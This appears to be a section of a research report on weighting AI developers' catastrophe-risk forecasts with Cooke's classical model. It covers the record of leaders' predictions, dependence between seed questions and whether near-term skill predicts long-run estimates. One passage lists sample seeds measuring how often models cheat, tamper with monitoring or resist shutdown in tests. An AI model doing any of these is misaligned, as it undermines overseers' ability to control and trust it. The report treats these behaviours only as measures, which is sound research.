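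The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (Murphy et al., 2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 a slightly easier question, how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026.

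Todd (2026) compares these and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress most, and AI experts less so. He finds that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

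He cites a forecast by superforecasters that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. He acknowledges his own misses. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

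Todd's ranking is a judgement rather than a score. The panels answered fixed questions and gave ranges, but Todd had to choose which remarks by company leaders to count, and did so after seeing what happened. This makes his verdict on leaders the least reliable part of the comparison.

One group of outsiders made detailed forecasts as bold as the leaders'. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within three years. In February 2026, two of its writers graded its quantitative predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was too low. According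 to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### What developers predicted

The eight predictions below come from companies that train frontier models or from people at those companies. Most appear in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly effort to collect and grade such predictions.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
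|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, though "join" is vague |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and may write nearly all of it in 12 | First part missed; second part roughly true at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
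| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Models will work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | Depends on the success rate required |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | Far too low |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI will handle most software engineering in six to 12 months | Open until January 2027 |

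Amodei's prediction about code shows how much a verdict can depend on the grader. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to cover all the code anyone produces. On that reading it clearly failed, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded when the six months were up. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code, but still judged it unmet after seven months.

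In January 2026, however, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In March, a year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) took a skeptical look back at it but concluded that AI may well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. *2025 in AI predictions* had already rejected lines of code as a measure because they are a poor indicator of who did the work. Amodei was therefore wrong at six months on any reading, but right at 12 if the analyst counts lines and looks at a company like Anthropic.

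Altman's prediction about a research assistant has a different problem. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, recounts that Altman called such a system "plausible" by September 2026 in an October 2025 livestream. That September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

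Later figures from the company make this look generous. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. But with a definition that loose, an outside grader could reasonably have marked the prediction either way. The coding failures also count against Amodei's prediction for January 2027.

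Schrittwieser's prediction also doesn't specify a success rate. METR's 80% time horizon was about three hours in May 2026, well short of a working day. Models can complete much longer tasks half the time, so the prediction probably came true at a 50% success rate.

OpenAI's prediction about discoveries is the clearest case of a developer underestimating AI progress. In 2025, the company wrote that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026, it had published its models' solutions to a Millennium Prize Problem and to hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, about two years before it had expected the more significant discoveries.

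Musk instead overestimated progress, then repeated his forecast with a later date. In 2025 he predicted that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". With under four weeks of 2026 left, it has not arrived.

Predictions about risk thresholds are rarer. OpenAI's 2025 statement on biology, described earlier, came true but was too vague to score.

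Counting only hits and misses gives a harsh picture of the forecasts. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including those by Musk and Altman and Amodei's on code. The only hit was the olympiad gold medal, which it credits to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. Todd judges company leaders less harshly because he considers how late their predictions came true. The ledger marks both Amodei's 90% prediction and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would outperform radiologists by 2021 as missed, although Amodei's may have been a few months early and Hinton's has looked wrong for years.

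### Why these predictions cannot set weights

The classical model requires three quantiles for each answer, but these predictions mostly consist of a date and a word such as "may", "probably" or "plausible". An analyst could fill in the missing numbers, but the guess about what the speaker meant could change the developer's weight a hundredfold. Suppose a developer made three predictions of the form "in three to six months", and all three events took longer than six. The calibration score is 0.0004 if the analyst treats each range as a 90% range, and 0.04 if the analyst treats it as a 50% range.

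In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within three years. Nobody can score this forecast until 2028, and people disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means.

The speakers also answered different questions. Musk forecast superintelligence, Amodei forecast code and Altman forecast research assistants. If Amodei does better than Musk, this may only be because he picked an easier subject. An analyst also cannot compute a sensible information score without several experts' answers to the same question.

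Selection also biases the record. *2025 in AI predictions* notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect striking progress. Reporters repeat the boldest predictions, and AI Forecast Ledger deliberately logs the "loudest". A leader who correctly but privately expected a quiet year would not appear in these collections. Developers therefore probably look more over-optimistic in them than they would on a fixed set of questions.

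Even if a leader's forecasts were well scored, the analyst would still not have a record for the company. Altman and OpenAI both made predictions about research in the autumn of 2025. Altman's was about right, at least by OpenAI's measurements, but the company's prediction about discoveries was far too low. OpenAI would look like a good or a bad forecaster depending on which prediction the analyst used. Anthropic's statement about Nobel-level AI is one of the few company forecasts with a date, but one forecast isn't enough to score a company.

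### Whom would a scored record favour?

On questions about AI capabilities alone, a record covering the last few years would favour developers that expected fast progress, though not the fastest. A developer that shared Amodei's expectations would have predicted progress on code a little too early, and one that shared Musk's would have been wrong about superintelligence two years in a row. One that agreed with the median LEAP expert would have underestimated progress on coding problems and time horizons. Adding questions about revenue would further favour developers that expected fast progress, because even the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey expected only half the revenue that the companies earned.

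The pattern weakens when the questions concern AI's effects on society. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and were right. The AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to grow far more than it did. Scoring developers on such questions would favor more cautious ones over those that predicted rapid upheaval.

Adding questions from outside AI could erase the difference. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' large lead on the four AI questions disappeared in the full set of 38. In the classical model, a mixed set can also hide a consistent bias. If a developer always underestimates progress in AI and always overestimates progress in climate technology, some true answers will fall above its ranges and others below them. These misses partly offset each other, so the developer could appear well calibrated despite being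 consistently wrong about AI.

Seeds about AI therefore make sense for a target question about AI, but the weights depend on which part of the subject the seeds cover. Of the 12 sample seeds listed earlier, at least four directly measure capabilities and none measures employment, growth or public opinion. If developers had answered a similar set in early 2025, those that expected AI to improve quickly would probably have received the weight.

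## How many independent seed questions does AI progress provide?

The outcomes of questions about AI progress often share a cause. Suppose a developer forecasts 20 benchmark scores for the end of 2027, and a new training method lifts all 20 above the ranges the developer gave. The developer failed to foresee one thing, but under the classical model this counts as 20 separate misses, and the developer's calibration score is close to zero. Rivals that missed the same advance would score as badly. Treating such questions as independent tests makes the evidence against all these developers look stronger than it is.

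### How many seeds a fair test needs

Ten seeds are not many, even when they are independent. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated experts of known quality to test how often the calibration score ranks them correctly. One expert was perfectly calibrated, and another was severely overconfident, with 90% ranges that contained the true answer only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert had a 24% chance of outscoring the calibrated one with five independent seeds and a 14% chance with ten. With ten seeds, the overconfident expert would also pass a calibration test at the 5% level nearly half the time.

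Cooke's rule of thumb is that 20 independent seeds can distinguish severe overconfidence from good calibration. Ten are enough if the expert's guesses are also consistently too high or too low. Milder faults are much harder to detect. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer 80% of the time, even 50 seeds do not reliably distinguish that expert from a perfectly calibrated one.

Small differences take far more data to detect. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe estimated in 2015 that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, or about 129 sets of 12 seed questions. The classical model is meant to detect much larger differences, which real panels often contain.

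Analysts have usually settled for fewer seeds because experts get tired. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, up from the eight to ten that Cooke suggested in 1991, and say their figure comes from experience rather than from studies of fatigue. Eggstaff and colleagues suggest in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014) that there may be a maximum useful number of seeds. In *Cooke's Classical Model* (2025), de Nooy removed questions from 49 studies and found that some kinds of pooled forecast were more stable in studies with more questions, while others showed no clear trend.

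Fatigue matters less for AI developers, which could give a team several weeks to answer 100 questions. They would have more trouble finding 100 questions whose answers do not all depend on the same few events.

### Correct ranges can miss together

The classical model's test assumes that whether one true answer falls inside an expert's range has no bearing on where the others fall. Calleo points out that good calibration does not guarantee this. Even if each range has exactly the right chance of containing its answer, the ranges can still miss together.

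In the most extreme case, a single cause determines where all 20 benchmark scores fall. If the developer's ranges are exactly right, there is a 5% chance that every score exceeds its 95% quantile, a 45% chance that every score lies between its median and that quantile, and so on. All 20 answers therefore always land in the same bin. Even if it is an inner bin, T is about 32 and the calibration score is about 0.0000005, so a perfectly calibrated developer would fail this test every time.

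Real seeds are less closely related. To measure this, Calleo first converts each true answer's position in the expert's distribution into a standardised error. An answer at the expert's 84th percentile, for example, is about one standard deviation above the median on a bell curve. The correlation ρ between two seeds is the correlation between their standardised errors, so two benchmarks can rise in step every year and still have a ρ of zero if the expert foresees the common rise.

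Even an ideal forecaster would have correlated errors, because nobody can foresee every common cause. Calleo shows that these correlations are weaker for better-informed experts. A developer that knew about the new training method in advance would be less surprised by the results on all 20 benchmarks, and its remaining errors would be less correlated.

### From seeds asked to effective seeds

Pollsters have a similar problem. If they interview five people in each of 20 households, they get 100 answers but fewer than 100 independent opinions, because people who live together tend to agree. Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect, which is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of the results. Calleo derives one for the shares of answers in the classical model's four bins. For N seeds with design effect δ,

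effective number of seeds = N / δ

If δ is 2, then 20 seeds carry as much information as ten independent ones. The full formula for δ adds up contributions from every pair of seeds. If every pair has a correlation of at least ρ_min, and ρ_min is above zero, a simpler bound follows:

δ ≥ 1 + 0.2714 × (N − 1) × ρ_min

The design effect therefore grows almost as fast as the number of seeds. Dividing N by this bound shows that the effective number of seeds always stays below 1 / (0.2714 × ρ_min), or 3.684 / ρ_min. If the smallest correlation is 0.25, the analyst gets at most about 15 effective seeds, even from a thousand questions.

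The table below applies Calleo's full formula to sets in which every pair of seeds has the same correlation. Its last row gives the ceiling.

| Seeds asked | Effective seeds if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.25 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 26 | 11 | 5 |
| Any number | below 37 | below 15 | below 7.4 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 12 questions to 100 adds about one effective seed.

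It is unclear which column fits AI. Scores on different benchmarks share much of their variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks.

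These figures compare different models, and forecasters already expect a large new model to beat a small old one on everything. The correlation of forecast errors could therefore be much lower. In the forecasting record described earlier, the errors on AI in the 2022 tournament all went in the same direction, but those on benchmarks in the one-year survey for 2025 did not. Unforeseen advances have more time to accumulate over three years than over one, so long-range seed questions are probably more dependent on one another than short-range ones.

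### How often good experts fail

Calleo simulated panels of six calibrated experts to see how many experts would score below 0.05, which about 5% should. Each seed had a position on a square map, and seeds close together tended to surprise the experts in the same direction. With independent seeds, between about 3% and 6% of experts scored below 0.05. With the strongest dependence, the share was 14% for 10 seeds, 25% for 20, 57% for 50 and 68% for 100.

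The 68% figure applies to a set far larger than analysts normally use. For a set of 10 to 20 seeds, the simulations suggest that a calibrated developer would fail three to five times as often as it should. The trend is still worrying, because adding questions, the obvious remedy for a weak test, made this problem worse. The 100 seeds in the last case were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones.

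Dependence between seed questions lowered the scores of less-informed experts most. In another simulation, calibrated experts with only general knowledge scored below 0.05 about a quarter of the time when dependence was strong. A developer that honestly gives wide ranges because it lacks inside information could be given less weight for the same reason.

The simplest correction is to divide T by δ before looking up the p-value. The standard software already does this through a setting called calibration power, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. When every expert on a panel is poorly calibrated, they consider a plain average much better than weights optimised through this setting. Calleo's method estimates the value from the pattern of errors, which leaves analysts less freedom to tune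 it towards a desired result. A more elaborate correction, which simulates the dependent seeds, cut the failure rate among calibrated experts to 3–6% when Calleo supplied the true correlations, but up to 13% still failed when the method had to estimate them.

The correction also lets more bad experts pass. Calleo simulated overconfident experts whose ranges were 65% as wide as they should have been. With 30 independent seeds, the test failed 65% of them. When the seeds were fairly strongly dependent, the test failed 34% of them with the right correction and 72% without it, but the uncorrected test also failed 28% of the calibrated experts.

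### Real panels

Calleo then recalculated the scores in 45 published studies, which had 453 experts and a median of ten seeds. Three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. If the design effect in every study were 2, that proportion would fall to just over half. The low pass rates used to argue for performance weights may therefore partly reflect related seeds, although many experts would still fail.

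The weights changed less than the scores. With a design effect of 2, more than 5% of the weight moved in 44% of the studies, and a different expert ranked first in 9%. Optimised weights usually go to one or two experts, and dividing every expert's T by the same number leaves their order unchanged. These results use assumed design effects because most of the studies do not record enough about their seeds to estimate the real ones.

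Calleo could estimate the dependence between seeds for three studies, because their seeds covered similar quantities in several regions and periods. One panel forecast political violence, and eight of its 21 seeds were the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. An AI scheme would have the same structure if its seeds were each company's best score on each benchmark.

| Panel | Seeds asked | Effective seeds, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
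|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8–15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10–15 |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 | 8–14 |

Some poor forecasters still scored low after the correction. On political violence, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and only the best came close to 0.05 after the correction. On oil and growth, the leading expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107, and a second expert's weight rose from zero to 17%.

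### The three developers again

The earlier example gave imaginary Developers A, B and C ten seeds and treated them as independent. A design effect of 2 would make those seeds worth five. By Calleo's formula, this would happen if every pair of seeds had an error correlation of about 0.31, which is plausible for a set made up mostly of capability questions. The analyst halves each T and recomputes the rest:

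| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T divided by 2 | 0.44 | 4.28 | 12.19 |
| Calibration score before | 0.83 | 0.036 | 0.00002 |
| Calibration score after | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Weight before | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.006% |
| Weight after | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| Catastrophe estimate | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The pooled forecast rises from 1.3% to about 2.5%, although no developer has changed an answer. C's weight grows about 200-fold but remains small, and most of the increase in the forecast comes from B. If the analyst excludes everyone who scores below 0.05, B now qualifies, and the pooled forecast is 2.2% instead of the 1% given by A alone.

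A design effect of 3 would give 3.8%. If the ten seeds counted as only one independent seed, the result would be 8.8%, almost the same as the plain average of 8.7%, even though the weights would be unequal. All three calibration scores would be fairly high, so the information scores would matter much more, and C would get more weight than A largely for giving narrower ranges. With so little evidence about calibration, equal weights would be easier to defend.

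A more accurate calibration score does not necessarily produce a better pooled forecast. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did slightly worse on new questions than the uncorrected ones. With strong dependence, half the panel badly calibrated and no cut-off, the uncorrected weights reduced the forecast's error by 17% compared with a plain average, and the corrected weights by 14%. The uncorrected score penalised every expert too heavily, but it still penalised the badly calibrated experts most. When Calleo optimised the cut-off, the gains shrank to 4% and 2%.

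The main reason to correct the score is therefore to keep people from drawing wrong conclusions from it. If the ten seed questions were worth only five independent ones, a developer with sound ranges would do at least as badly as B about a quarter of the time. A regulator would then be wrong to tell B that its score of 0.036 shows its ranges are unsound.

### Surprise or bias?

Suppose AI advances faster in 2027 than every developer expected, and nearly all the true answers fall in the upper half of the developers' ranges or above them. The developers may habitually underestimate AI progress, in which case they deserve low scores. Or their ranges may have been sound, and 2027 was an unusual year that those ranges allowed for. Calleo shows that a single run of history cannot fully separate these explanations.

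The difficulty comes from how the method estimates dependence. It ranks an expert's errors from lowest to highest and checks whether similar questions have similar ranks. A constant bias shifts every error without changing the ranking, so the method doesn't count it as dependence. For the same reason, the method misses a surprise that shifts every answer equally, as a general acceleration of AI would across the whole seed set. In all three of the panels above, the estimated reach of the dependence hit the limit that Calleo had set in advance.

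The spread of the answers poses a similar problem. If some answers are far higher than expected and others far lower, the year may have been unusually turbulent, or all the developers may have been overconfident.

Comparing developers with one another does not solve the problem. A developer that always predicts rapid progress would do well in a year of rapid progress, whether or not it understood the cause. Dividing every T by the same δ would narrow its lead but keep it in first place. Holding back some of the seeds would not reveal the luck either, because the same acceleration would improve its score on those seeds too. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when splitting the set, so that the weights are tested on questions with a different cause.

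Evidence from other periods would help more. For oil prices or rainfall, an analyst can check decades of data to see how often many quantities move together, but AI benchmarks rarely stay useful for more than a few years. An error repeated over several periods would be stronger evidence of bias than a single surprise. However, the record of AI forecasts is short, and some forecasts in the survey for 2025 were too high and others too low.

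### Which questions would add evidence?

An analyst can learn more from the same number of seeds by choosing questions whose answers have different causes. Of the 12 sample seeds listed earlier, five depend mainly on how capable models become: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon, the virology test, the training speed-up and the number of higher risk tiers. Three depend on how models behave in tests: the rates of cheating, tampering with monitoring and resisting shutdown. The other four, on cybercrime losses, withheld models, reported incidents and deaths, have causes that overlap less.

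Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 within the group of five and within the group of three, and 0.1 between all other pairs. The 12 seeds are then equivalent to about seven independent seeds under Calleo's formula. Twelve benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 throughout would be equivalent to fewer than four. Variety nearly doubles the evidence in this example. However, the correlations are guesses, and those between groups could be higher than 0.1 because more capable models could also lead to more incidents and more cybercrime.

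Hanea and Nane want seed questions to be as diverse as possible, but the questions also have to stay close to the target. Hydrogen prices would probably be almost independent of benchmark scores, but for much the same reason an analyst would learn little from forecasts of them about how well a developer understands AI.

Asking again in later years would add evidence too, if developers make new forecasts after seeing the previous year's results. If they forecast 2027, 2028 and 2029 together, an unexpected jump in 2027 would probably make all three forecasts wrong. Recording each seed's subject, period and likely cause in advance would take very little effort, and would let the analyst estimate how much the seeds depend on each other and publish the effective number of seeds beside the actual number.

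Researchers who apply Cooke's ideas to AI models can get seed questions more easily. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) weights language models by their answers to exam questions, and sets aside a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. A scheme for weighting developers has to wait for events to settle its seed questions. If surprises in different years were unrelated, three yearly rounds of the 12 sample seeds would count as about 21 independent ones. By Cooke's rule of thumb, that is just enough to identify a severely overconfident developer, and the last answers would arrive in mid-2030.

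## Does skill on near-term questions carry over to catastrophe estimates?

Forecasting 12 seed questions well justifies giving a developer's catastrophe estimate more weight only if the skill carries over in three ways. It has to last, so that developers that did well one year tend to do well the next. It has to extend to other subjects, because a catastrophe would depend on how governments, companies and AI systems behave as well as on benchmark scores. It also has to extend to events that are decades away or have never happened. Researchers have good evidence that skill lasts, some evidence that it extends to other subjects, and very little evidence about distant events.

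### New questions of the same kind

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four forecasting tournaments on world politics. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. Each year, the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won, named its most accurate 2% superforecasters. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If luck had put them at the top, most would have slipped back towards the average the following year.

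Part of this may be due to the project putting its superforecasters in elite teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's success to finding talented people, but also to training in probability, teamwork, the elite teams and better algorithms for combining forecasts. This matters less for AI developers, which would answer as teams every year, but a developer's record could lose its value if the people behind it left.

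One good season is much weaker evidence than several. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the ten best humans in one spring's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions, were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup. Two is probably more than luck would produce in a large field, but a regulator who chose the spring's top ten would have chosen eight people who were not in the top ten by then. A set of 12 seed questions has only about a quarter as many questions as one of these contests.

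The classical model's data also suggest that skill is consistent. In the shuffling test described earlier, the experts in most panels who did well on some seeds also did well on others. But each panel's seeds came from a single study and a single field.

### Other subjects

Cooke, Mendel and Thijs reported in 1988 that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict their performance in their own field. General reasoning ability looks more promising as a predictor. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and undergraduates. One task concerned a device that screens engine parts for cracks. Of every 1,000 parts, ten are cracked. The device flags nine of those ten, but also ten of the 990 sound parts. Participants had to work out how likely a flagged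 part is to be cracked. The answer is about 47%, because nine of the 19 flagged parts are cracked. Of the superforecasters, 46% answered correctly, compared with 19% of ordinary forecasters and 6% of undergraduates.

Superforecasters did best or tied for best on every type of task. Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score, and its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in another (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). They conclude that good judgement may be a more unified skill than psychologists had thought.

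These tasks tested reasoning, though, and didn't require anyone to forecast in an unfamiliar field. The ordinary forecasters had also worked alone and without training in probability, so some of the gap may reflect experience. Superforecasters who got a probability problem wrong were usually about as far off as others who did.

Mellers and colleagues also mention studies that weighted forecasters by the logical consistency of their answers. The weighting made combined forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. An analyst could test developers this way without waiting for any events. But a company could easily have a statistician check its answers for consistency, so the test would probably stop distinguishing between developers once they knew about it.

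People can be well calibrated on one subject and overconfident on a neighbouring one. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey could give 80% ranges for their forecasts about 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how many of those ranges contained the answer. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the intended 80%, but the figure was 73% for public concern about technology and 58% for AI companies' revenue. The last two figures each depend on a single outcome, so one unusual year for revenue could explain the low one. Still, an analyst who had scored these people only on benchmarks would have trusted their revenue ranges too much.

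### Events decades away

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He concludes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that we can learn very little from them about the accuracy of such forecasts. Many are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and people could still disagree about whether it had. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but these rarely come with a probability. Different forecasters seldom answered the same questions, so their accuracy cannot be compared.

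The tournaments that identified superforecasters don't fill this gap, because their questions mostly looked a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Some questions stayed open longer, and Muehlhauser found a hint of lasting skill in them. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their skill fading fairly slowly, but these forecasts looked only about a year ahead, far short of 2100.

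The longest test so far covers 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts they had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or borders would move.

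Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate on their own subject than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising more alarms. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation. An advantage from expertise can therefore last for 25 years in one subject without carrying over to a related one.

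The proliferation result is encouraging but fragile, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is much more like an AI catastrophe. The table gives the average estimates. The last two columns show what each group should have estimated if it expected the risk to stay at the level in its own ten-year estimate.

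| Years from 1997 | Specialists | Others | Specialists, constant risk | Others, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 40% | 75% |

The specialists had the better record, but their estimates for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who is skilled does not reduce uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

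The agreement seems partly accidental, judging by the constant-risk columns. The specialists' figures are fairly consistent with each other, but the others' 100-year estimate is far too low for their ten-year one, unless they expected the danger to fall sharply. This comparison is rough because averages of many people's estimates don't compound exactly. Specialists may therefore have been better at reasoning about how risk builds up over time, even though they reached a similar final number.

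Two other results from the same group are more worrying for performance weighting. Forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread were almost uncorrelated with forecasts of nuclear war (−0.07 to 0.15). A general belief about whether nuclear deterrence is fragile correlated much more strongly with the estimated risk of war, with a strength of 0.55 at ten years and 0.77 at 100 years. If AI is similar, a developer's catastrophe estimate may depend mostly on a broad view, such as whether people can control systems smarter than themselves, and seed questions about benchmarks would barely test that view.

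### Accurate forecasters did not agree about risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test of whether accuracy on near-term questions correlates with a particular view of catastrophe. Its participants answered short-run forecasting questions and estimated the risks to humanity by 2100. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

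Once 38 short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and plotted each group's median estimate of each risk. Accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular level of estimated risk. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

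The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had earlier reported that the tournament participants who were best at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute asked for these predictions partly to find out whether skill at making them is an early sign of good long-range judgement. But predicting what other forecasters think is different from predicting what will happen. People often assume that others think as they do, so participants with typical views may have had an advantage.

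As a counterexample, a reader of that announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records in another contest, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample is tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

The AI Digest survey allows a similar comparison, though for timelines rather than risk. Respondents with later timelines had a small benchmark lead, scoring 0.059 against −0.014, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. One year of benchmark results also could not show which group's timelines were more accurate over the next 20 years.

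One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree about how closely benchmarks track real progress towards it.

Similarly, the people in the tournament who were most and least concerned about AI risk agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from its report quoted by a reader of the announcement. Forecasters who give nearly the same answers will get nearly the same scores, whichever of them is right about extinction.

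### What a correlation of zero means

The institute compared people's accuracy on near-term questions with how high their catastrophe estimates were. Nobody can yet measure how correct those estimates were, so the tournament does not show that near-term skill is useless for judging catastrophe.

Suppose the best estimate anyone could make today is 5%. Skilled forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while unskilled ones are spread evenly from 0% to 10%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation between skill and the size of the estimate is zero, even though skilled forecasters are much closer to the best estimate. If this were true of the tournament, its skilled forecasters would agree with one another more than its unskilled ones do. An analyst could check that in the data, although close agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

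A strong correlation would not have proved much either. The 38 questions favoured people who habitually expect little to change, and such people would also give a low risk of extinction. That habit would make accuracy on the questions correlate with low extinction estimates, whether or not it works for forecasting AI.

The zero does have a practical consequence for weighting. If w stands for each forecaster's weight before the analyst scales the weights to add up to one, and x for each forecaster's estimate, then

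pooled forecast − plain average = Cov(w, x) / average weight

The covariance, Cov(w, x), measures how much higher weights tend to accompany higher estimates. If accuracy on the seed questions is unrelated to the size of the estimate, the covariance will be close to zero in a large panel, and the pooled forecast will be about the same as the plain average.

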